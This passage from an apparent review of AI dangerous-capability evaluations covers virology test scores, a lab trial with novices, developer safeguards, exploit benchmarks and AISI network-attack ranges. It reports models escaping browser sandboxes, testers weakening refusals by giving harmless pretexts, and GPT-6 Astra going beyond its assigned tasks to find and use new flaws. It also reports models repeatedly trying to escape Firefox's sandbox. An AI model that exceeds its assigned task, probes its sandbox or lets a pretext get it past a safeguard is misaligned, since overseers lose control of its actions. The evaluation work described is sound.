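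That is still useful, but it changes the comparison. A researcher with a failed experiment normally asks several colleagues, whereas each expert in the baseline worked alone. A group of three or four virologists might have scored much closer to o3.

Some of the experts' answers may also be wrong. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts, and it asked how to measure progress once expert answers are no longer a reliable standard.

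### Whether the models jumped

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first model to beat the median expert. It was released in February 2024, 14 months before SecureBio published the test. The results published in April 2025 therefore showed a lead that models had built up over several generations, and their sudden appearance is not evidence that the models improved suddenly.

The table shows how the lead grew, using scores for individual models. It combines results from SecureBio, percentiles from AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), and scores from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks dangerous AI capabilities. Dashes mark missing figures.

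| Model | Released | Score | Experts outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | – | 67% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | – | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, newer version | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | 89% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 28% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
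| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 43% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 40% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | – |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% |

No step in the table comes close to being a jump. The largest gain over the best earlier model from any developer is o3's 6.2-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, or about 20 questions. Its lead over o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, is about 9 points. Some models are missing from the table, but adding them could only divide these steps into smaller ones.

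The improvement looks larger in percentiles than in overall scores. GPT-4o outscored 53% of experts, and o1 outscored 89%. When many experts have similar scores, a small improvement can take a model past a lot of them. o1 also outscored more experts than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, despite a lower overall score, because the percentile compares a model with each expert only on that expert's questions.

The period before October 2024 is less clear. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, running each ten times on every test. On the text-only questions, the best score rose more than fourfold over that period, and o3 scored twice as high as the experts. If the experts scored about 22% on those questions, the best model in late 2022 scored less than 11%.

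The early models scored at most about half as well as the experts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had passed the median expert by February 2024. Even if one model made that whole improvement, accuracy would have risen from about one question in ten to perhaps one in four, which is a large gain but not a jump.

The underlying change may also have been less abrupt than "more than fourfold" suggests. Under the five-statement assumption, a score of 11% corresponds to judging 64% of statements correctly, compared with 85% for o3. An improvement of 21 points over 29 months and many models looks steady.

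### Which component improved

Better image reading can't be the main explanation, because Justen found the fourfold rise on questions without images. o3 also scored about twice as high as the experts on both the text-only questions and the whole test. If images had been the main obstacle for earlier models, or still were for o3, its lead would probably differ between the two.

Recall better explains how models first passed the experts. The questions were hard to answer with a web search, but a model can combine facts from many documents that no single search would bring together. Gemini 1.5 Pro also passed the median expert before the first reasoning models came out, so models didn't need reasoning training to reach expert level.

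Reasoning about failed experiments probably contributed to later gains. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI did not train as a reasoning model, scored 28%, less than o1 had scored two months earlier. Justen also found that extended reasoning usually raised scores. But models differ in many ways besides reasoning, and refusals may explain some of the differences in the table.

Separate scores for fundamental, tacit and visual questions would be better evidence than these comparisons. So would testing whether a model could solve a problem once given the relevant facts, much as researchers in the Incalmo experiment supplied what the models seemed to lack. For now, the gradual rise fits a general gain in reliability better than it fits models acquiring a missing component.

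### The newest scores

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI in April 2026, before the model's release. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done this before. On a harder set of open-ended biology questions, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an average below 14% for biologists with PhDs on that set.

Open models have also outscored the experts. Reflection tested 13 of them, including its own Beam, on the text-only part of a revised edition of the test from July 2026. GLM-5.2 scored highest, with 56.4%, and Beam scored 52%, compared with 21.1% for experts. Beam's score is not comparable with GPT-5.5's, although the figures look the same, because the revised edition has 279 questions instead of 322 and Reflection used only the 107 without images.

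Progress on the original test seems to have slowed. The best score rose by about 10 points in the six months before o3 and by about 8 in the year after. The models may be approaching the highest score the answer key allows, because correct answers get no credit where the key is wrong. Justen found that scores on several other biology tests had levelled off well below 100%, and suspected errors in the questions.

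All these tests measure answers to questions that someone else has already described well. Bryce Cai of SecureBio notes in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the virology test covers only single exchanges, with no follow-up questions. Real troubleshooting usually takes several rounds, and someone has to carry out the advice each time.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

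The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, which had outscored 94% of the virologists. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous exchanges. Everyone had taken a four-hour course in using language models before the assignment.

The five tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with materials that can't cause disease. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

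The main measure was the share of people who completed the three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

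The interval is wide because very few participants finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had also expected far more people to succeed. Given how few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is decent evidence against a very large effect, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

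Results on the individual tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the internet group, which had a 55.3% success rate. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference in success rates on that task was significant.

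After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helps at all. The estimate deserves some caution because they had not planned the analysis in advance and it combines hard tasks with easier ones.

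They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group did better at every step except the last step of assembling DNA. AI seems to have helped people get further without helping more of them finish, and the all-or-nothing main measure did not capture that progress. With more time, some of those people might have finished.

### Why the test and the trial disagree

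The trial's records suggest several reasons why good test scores did not lead to completed work. When participants asked for help assembling DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes an expert might have noticed. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

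Some participants also underused the models. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although two thirds of the questions in the virology test include one. But people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use might not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because physical technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

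SecureBio had already acknowledged in 2025 that a person needs some expertise to ask a detailed troubleshooting question, but it argued that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves could teach a beginner enough to use expert advice. The trial only weakly supports that argument. Participants with AI got further than those without it, but few completed the core tasks in eight weeks.

Ho and Berg had also warned that laboratory trials could mislead. A trial might overstate the danger by providing a laboratory that an attacker would have to build or gain access to, or understate it because real attackers could be more determined and spend much more time on the work. Both concerns apply here. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and they tested each task separately, so nobody had to use the product of one task in the next.

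The researchers who ran the trial say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The trial used mid-2025 models, and they note that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors in analysing sequences, which was one of the main obstacles. The trial also included no experienced biologists, who would probably have been better at spotting bad advice. It is good evidence that a model's high test score doesn't mean it can make a beginner competent, but it provides little information about how much the same model could help a trained virologist.

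### How developers responded

In May 2025, a month after SecureBio published the test, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The company designed that level for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then use, biological and similar weapons. Anthropic called the step precautionary and did not claim that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted in Ho and Berg).

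The virology test was one of about ten biological evaluations that Anthropic reported for Opus 4, and the public evidence doesn't show how much it influenced the decision. Other parts of the decision are also hard to check. One trial measured how much the model improved people's plans for acquiring a bioweapon, and Anthropic would have considered a fivefold improvement a sign of significant additional risk. Ho and Berg point out that people using only the internet scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would mean a score of 125%. Anthropic did not say whether scores could go above 100%.

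Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified. In their view, a low score on such tests is good evidence that a model adds little danger, while a high score is ambiguous. They considered the virology test more informative than the other public tests developers commonly used, since it covers practical problems with viruses. But they didn't think the tests available at the time provided strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build a weapon.

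AI Frontiers, in a commentary published with the test, argued for acting sooner because models could give hundreds of millions of people skills that had been limited to a few hundred from top virology programmes. It proposed that developers block detailed help with the most dangerous pathogens by default, except for researchers whose identity and purpose they had checked. It warned that effective filters take months to build, so a developer that waits for proof of danger will leave a period without protection. The 14 months between Gemini 1.5 Pro and the publication of the test support that warning.

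The argument's weakest point is the claim that publicly available models increase the risk "by orders of magnitude". That estimate is based on the assumption that anyone who can consult a model has a virologist's skills, but the trial suggests that most people would not have them even with a model's help. The drawbacks of blocking a narrow range of requests are still small compared with the harm it might prevent, so the proposal doesn't depend on the estimate's accuracy.

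At least one other developer, xAI, added safeguards to its systems because of the virology results, according to the Center for AI Safety.

Safeguards since then have mostly been aimed at overtly dangerous requests, not at virology in general. GPT-5.5 refused none of the questions in the virology test, even though it often refused tasks in which it had to use software to design proteins with potentially harmful uses. In about 22 hours of conversation, three biologists working for SecureBio found that it usually redirected dangerous requests to general information. They could sometimes weaken its refusals by giving a harmless reason for the request, and some refusals still contained part of the answer. SecureBio thought this behaviour would probably limit the help available to beginners, but might still leave experienced people with useful guidance. (OpenAI had switched off its separate biological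 filter for these tests, so ordinary users would face an additional obstacle.)

Reflection, by contrast, rated its own model's effect on biological-weapons risk as "Limited" in the *Beam Model Technical Report* of November 2026. It did so even though Beam outscored o3's 2025 result and more than doubled the experts' score (on a different edition of the test). The report stresses that the virology test doesn't measure laboratory success or how much a model improves a user's work, which is consistent with the trial. Two other open models scored higher than Beam on the test, so releasing Beam probably added little to the virology advice people could already get for free.

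Reflection's rating and Anthropic's precaution don't strictly contradict each other, because the companies use different frameworks and Anthropic was responding to what it could not rule out. But an open model arguably calls for more caution than a closed one at the same level of ability. Anyone can download Beam and retrain it to refuse less, and Reflection can't add a filter to copies that run on other people's computers.

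## Spring 2026: From finding software flaws to exploiting them

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could find serious flaws in the Firefox browser but almost never managed to exploit them. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that April, exploited flaws from the same collection in most of its attempts. Two academic benchmarks published in May showed more clearly where other models failed.

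### The Firefox comparison

Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could exploit the Firefox flaws it had found by asking it to write exploits that would read and write a file on the target system. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more runs.

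"Several hundred" is too vague to compare with 181, but Anthropic gave more detail in the system card for Mythos Preview. It had turned the experiment into a fixed evaluation with 50 groups of crashes and five trials for each, or 250 trials in total. Mythos Preview therefore succeeded in 72% of trials. Anthropic reported a success rate of 0.8% for Opus 4.6 on the same evaluation, which is again two trials.

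The evaluation gave half credit for partial control, meaning a crash the model could steer. Opus 4.6 reached at least partial control in 15% of trials, compared with 84% for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 turned 2 of its 38 such trials into full exploits, and Mythos Preview turned 181 of its 210. Mythos Preview was better at both steps, but the larger improvement was in getting from partial control to a full exploit.

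The target was easier to exploit than Firefox itself. Anthropic ran the browser's JavaScript engine in a test program that imitated the part of Firefox that handles web pages. The program lacked the sandbox that normally confines this part and Firefox's other defences, which an attacker would need further exploits to get past.

Each of the 250 trials started from one of the 50 groups of crashes, but the model could choose which flaw to exploit, and almost every successful run used the same two. The 72% therefore mostly measures how reliably Mythos Preview could exploit those two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Overall, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably.

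Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better with the two flaws removed. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet 4.6 recognised these flaws as the most promising but couldn't use them to gain control over memory, so it did better when it had to try others. If so, the ability to identify the best flaws came before the ability to exploit them.

Carlini and colleagues describe a broader test in which Anthropic runs each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source software and grades the worst crash it causes from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest grades, one at grade 3, and none at grade 5. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest grades, slightly more than double, along with a handful at grades 3 and 4 and ten at grade 5. Ten takeovers in roughly 7,000 runs is a low rate,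 but many of the entry points may have had no exploitable flaw.

### Where models got stuck on ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives partial credit, so it can show which part of an exploit a model fails to build. It sorts 16 capabilities into five tiers. A model first runs the faulty code, then triggers the flaw. Next it gains control over memory inside V8's sandbox, which walls off the memory that holds a web page's objects. Then it must reach memory outside the sandbox, and finally it takes over the program and runs code of its choice. In a real browser, this last tier would be like taking over one tab, not the whole computer.

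A program checked each capability separately. To test whether an exploit could read memory, for instance, the program hid a random number that the exploit had to return, then repeated the test with the memory arranged differently. Models received a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no working exploit. V8's normal defences were on. Each model had three runs per flaw, each with up to 300 turns. A turn was one round of thinking and one use of a tool.

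The table shows on how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each tier in at least one run.

| Model | Ran the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Control outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
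| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model could trigger some of the flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress inside the sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it.

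The other models' failures were concentrated at the step of escaping the sandbox, as we would expect if they lacked one component. Together, they gained control inside the sandbox 54 times but escaped only twice. Mythos Preview escaped on 21 of 35 flaws, and on 18 of those 21 it then ran its own code. The weaker models had probably gained control on the easier flaws, which makes their failure to escape more striking.

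Escaping the sandbox is itself a long task, however. When Mythos Preview fully exploited a flaw, it typically had control inside the sandbox by about turn 60 and finished between turns 110 and 200. The other models may therefore have lacked one skill, or been too unreliable at the many small actions involved. Lee and Brumley think the models were limited by their reasoning rather than the turn budget, since failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit.

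Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 flaws, not 18. Their figure adds a second set of three runs per flaw, in which the agent software told models to keep going if they stopped early and to wrap up near the end. No other model succeeded even once in either set. GPT-5.5 did succeed on one flaw in OpenAI's own agent software, and Bugcrowd, a security company with which Brumley is affiliated, counts two. (Bugcrowd also claims that GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox about half the time, which conflicts with the paper's figures.)

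A change in the test is unlikely to explain these results. With the extra prompting, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 8, down from 16, but no model other than Mythos Preview reached the top tier. The models had the same number of turns, but Mythos Preview's runs cost $204 on average, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5 and $30 for Opus 4.7.

Part of the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 may also reflect the difference between Anthropic's largest models and the next size down, rather than progress over time. Lee and Brumley note that results for Anthropic's models followed their size, with Mythos Preview at the top and Haiku at the bottom. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, a later model in the same line, also substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench.

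The flaws and accounts of how to exploit them were public, so models could have learned some solutions in training. The random checks stop a model from copying fixed memory addresses, and they rejected 429 exploits that contained them. But they can't stop a model from reusing a published technique. The best evidence against copying is a single case in which Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee and the author of an earlier exploit had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex. Nothing about the plan was public.

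Accounts of who ran the tests conflict. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the company ran all the Claude models and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's developers to verify. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits but was not involved in the measurements. They published transcripts only for the public models, so outsiders can't check Mythos Preview's runs.

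### ExploitGym, with and without defences

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, and 193 in the Linux kernel. Each model received a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, and had one attempt of up to two hours. The main test ran with standard defences off. The researchers then turned them on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved.

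| Model | Solved, defences off | Still solved, defences on | Solved using any flaw, defences off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 11 |

Mythos Preview solved more than ten times as many tasks as Opus 4.6, but it still succeeded on only 17.5% of the flaws, up from 1.7%. If about 65% of the flaws are exploitable, as the developers estimate, the success rate on exploitable flaws rose from about 3% to 27%, and 27% only just meets the standard of frequent success. The size of the jump also depends heavily on the choice of predecessor, because Mythos Preview solved only about three times as many tasks as GPT-5.4.

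The results with defences off complicate the idea that getting out of the sandbox was the missing component. Turning off V8's sandbox removes that step, much as the Incalmo toolkit had done some of the work for models attacking networks. If it had been the only obstacle for Opus 4.6, the model should have done well without it, but it solved just 2 of the 185 V8 tasks. It must also have lacked something earlier in the process. GPT-5.5 fits the idea better, since it solved 27 V8 tasks with defences off but only 3 of those with them on. (Those defences included address randomisation as well as the sandbox.)

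When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 solved almost nothing new after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving tasks after two hours. Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than Opus 4.6, apparently because it often classified a flaw as unexploitable and stopped. Its runs averaged 14 minutes, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. A model's score can therefore depend on how long it keeps working as well as on its skill.

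Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions that the other models did not, although Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts. Nobody has published a run of Mythos Preview without the file, so its effect is unknown. If it helped, it probably wasn't mainly by making the model work longer, because Opus 4.6 made nearly as many model calls per task (286) as Mythos Preview (289).

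### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, ExploitBench was of little use for comparing the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 100% on it, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol scored 30.3%. OpenAI ran Astra without its production safeguards on both tests.

OpenAI also built a version of ExploitBench from flaws dating from June to August 2026, because models might have learned about older ones in training. Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. This gap is much closer to a jump than either of the other two results.

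The drop between the old and new sets should not be attributed entirely to memorized solutions, because the sets appear to be scored differently and the newer flaws may have been harder. The standard ExploitBench score is an average share of capabilities, as Epoch AI notes, while OpenAI describes the results on its new set in terms of code execution, which appears to be all-or-nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol could have had much of the necessary skill and still scored 5.5%, which would make part of the rise to 39.0% a scoring effect.

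During the test, Astra went beyond the tasks OpenAI had set by finding and using two previously unreported flaws. Some of its successes may therefore reflect an ability to find flaws as well as exploit them.

### How large the jump was

Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's index of security benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes much of that lead to ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's cyber ranges and a test on smart contracts, so the index mainly summarizes the results already described and is not separate evidence for them. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead of trend, and its 90% interval of 1 to 5 months overlaps with Mythos Preview's interval of 3 to 13 months.

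That overlap is relevant to the dispute over whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and had been released without catastrophe. ExploitBench supports Epoch AI's reply that such comparisons relied on an early version of Mythos Preview or on nearly saturated tests. ExploitGym partly supports the sceptics, because the two models were close when exploits of any flaw counted (226 and 210), and GPT-5.5 solved more of the Linux tasks (22 to 12).

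The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about GPT-5.5's abilities, because the public didn't have unrestricted access to them. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, in 88% of cases the filters blocked the model before it used any tools, and in the rest it made no progress towards an exploit.

Mythos Preview's lead over other models looks very different on SCONE-bench, the smart-contract test. Smart contracts are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and a model must find a flaw in one and use it to steal the money in a simulation. Cheng and colleagues updated the test with 12 contracts that attackers had exploited after every model's training data ended. Given eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model.

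By this measure, Mythos Preview was a fairly ordinary step, because a 75% rise is very small on Anthropic's steep trend for this test. The simulated revenue had doubled every 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5 and every 0.7 months since. At the faster rate, a 75% rise takes about 17 days.

Revenue is a poor guide to skill, though, because it depends on how much money each contract held. Exploiting one additional valuable contract can double a model's total. The 0.7-month doubling time was also fitted to a group of models that included Mythos Preview, so it is less surprising that the model was on trend. At that rate, revenue would grow almost 400-fold in six months, which is impossible on a set of 12 contracts. The share of contracts exploited, which Epoch AI uses in its index, would be a steadier measure.

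The Firefox result and ExploitBench are better evidence of a jump, because every model attempted the same tasks and readers can see, step by step, where the older models failed. It is much less certain how far the jump exceeded what one should have expected. An interval of 3 to 13 months could mean that a model arrived one release early or a year early.

### Finding flaws improved earlier

Models were already good at finding software flaws before Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues had used Opus 4.6 to find high- and critical-severity flaws almost everywhere they looked, including in cryptographic software and the Linux kernel. Anthropic estimated from its first Firefox experiment that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one.

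The same two models differ much less on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw from a description. Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview 83%, according to the system card. On the Firefox test they scored 0.8% and 72%. CyberGym may understate the gain, because it is easier than searching for an unknown flaw and Epoch AI considers it close to saturated. Still, Opus 4.6's score shows that it was already good at triggering known flaws.

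According to Epoch AI, the security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to advertise Mythos Preview. This suggests that the necessary knowledge was widespread, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it unprompted in a large codebase. A model that also flagged sound code would be of little use to anyone who had to check its reports.

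The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, had already used several AI scanners when they tried Mythos Preview. Of the five problems it reported, four were false alarms and one was a real, low-severity flaw. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Those tools may have been just as good, or the code may have had few serious flaws left. Either way, code this clean is a poor test of differences between models.

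Newly reported high- and critical-severity flaws across 21 notable organisations exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. But Anthropic had just started Project Glasswing, which gave organisations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits to secure their software. The extra searching would have raised the count even if Mythos Preview had been no better than Opus 4.6.

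Mozilla, which develops Firefox, gives the most detailed account of both effects. It fixed about 20 to 30 security flaws a month through 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws fixed in April's main release, and Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high severity. Early experiments with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced too many false alarms to be practical.

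The engineers credit both better models and better software around them. They built a system that lets a model write and run test cases to check its suspicions, first used it with Opus 4.6, and found an "impressive amount" of previously unknown flaws. They then ran it in parallel on many machines and switched to Mythos Preview, which they found was better at spotting, demonstrating and explaining flaws. However, more than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and the monthly figures count each flaw when Mozilla shipped a fix, not when a model found it.

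Mozilla's account is good evidence that Mythos Preview improved the search, but measuring the improvement would require running Opus 4.6 in the finished system, on the same version of Firefox and with the same budget. The 271 flaws also shouldn't be counted as exploits, because Mozilla rates severity by the kind of crash and usually doesn't check whether an attacker could use it. Its logs also show that models tried many times to escape Firefox's sandbox by a route that an earlier redesign had closed.

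The clearest practical gain in finding flaws may be less time wasted on false reports. Epoch AI reports that both Cloudflare and the maintainers of curl noticed that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms, although it did raise four at curl. The model also rates severity well. Experts who reviewed 198 of its reports for Carlini and colleagues agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

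Some of that gain probably comes from the jump in exploitation, because a model that can build an exploit can prove that a flaw is real. This ability should matter least for flaws that cause a detectable crash, because an automatic tool can already prove those are real. Anthropic had sent Mozilla 112 reports of such flaws from Opus 4.6, and all were genuine.

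## April to December 2026: Attacks on whole simulated networks

One working exploit usually gives an attacker control of a single program or machine. Taking over a company's network also requires finding other machines, obtaining login details, moving between systems and recovering when something fails. AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can do all of this without help. In April 2026 a model completed one of the ranges for the first time, and by December two models had beaten a significantly harder one in every run they finished.

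### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company's network with 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, the best earlier model from any developer, ten runs each with up to 100 million tokens per run, so token budget can't explain the difference in their results.

| Model | Complete runs | Average steps |
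|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – |

AISI gave the figure for GPT-5.5 as two runs in its first report on the model and three in a later post, without explaining the change. Either figure puts GPT-5.5 close to the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

That first checkpoint improved moderately on Opus 4.6 in average steps completed, from half of the range to a little over two thirds.

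The p^n formula gives a rough idea of how much of the jump is a scoring effect. A model that averages 16 of 32 steps before its first failure has a success rate of about 0.953 per step, and should complete about 22% of its runs. A model that averages 22 steps has a success rate of about 0.976 per step and should complete about 46%. By this estimate the completion rate only doubled. Opus 4.6 would have failed all ten runs about one time in twelve, which is unlikely but not remarkable. Much of the apparent jump could therefore come from the scoring and the small number of runs. (The formula ends a run at the first failure, whereas a model on the range can try again, so the estimate is crude.)

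The averages could also reflect a hard step somewhere past the middle that Mythos Preview sometimes got through and Opus 4.6 never did. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps in total, 96 of them in its three successful runs. Its seven failed runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6's average, so most of the rise came from the successful runs. Counting the failures at each step would help distinguish a hard step from a general gain in reliability.

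The newer checkpoint's results are stronger evidence of an improvement over Opus 4.6 than the first checkpoint's. If the newer checkpoint were no better than Opus 4.6, all six successes in their twenty combined runs would belong to the newer checkpoint less than 1% of the time. The same calculation for the first checkpoint's three successes gives 11%. The difference between the two checkpoints, three complete runs against six, could easily be luck.

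### Cooling Tower

AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the computer systems that control industrial equipment. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview never completed it. The model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. The most likely reason seems to be a general improvement. The obstacle had been ordinary network intrusion, and the newer checkpoint also did better on The Last Ones, which is almost entirely network intrusion. If the first checkpoint had lacked some skill specific to industrial equipment, its runs should have reached that equipment before failing.

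AISI limited its conclusion from these results to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker could already reach. It expected ranges without defences to become so easy that they would no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another, and it began building harder ones.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, the hardest of the new ranges, which imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it and worked with SpecterOps, a US security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes separate systems for the company's general business, management and research. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal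 traffic, and security software on the machines.

AISI planted a weak route in The Last Ones for models to find. Zero Energy has no such route, and the NCSC's design review found no complete path to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. A planted route guarantees that a range can be solved. Without one, a score of zero could mean that the model was too weak or that the task was impossible. AISI could not have told which if it had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol.

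Each model started on a machine that could reach the network, but it had no login details for that network. AISI gave it only the goal: to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems and prove it by recovering an encoded form of an administrator's password. The models had no internet access.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
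| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to complete the range.

The headline figure of five hours comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some reports contrasted this with the five months AISI had spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI spent those months building the range, so the contrast doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

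AISI recorded the maximum score on Zero Energy the first time it used the range. The two Astra models had the same success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of the time and money. Later models can improve only on speed and cost in this version of the range.

### Whether Sol had a fair test

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and its next generation, GPT-6 Astra, about two months later. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) gives the launch date as 3 September. The change from no successes to eleven out of eleven is the clearest jump in any of the security tests, but the two models may not have been tested under equal conditions.

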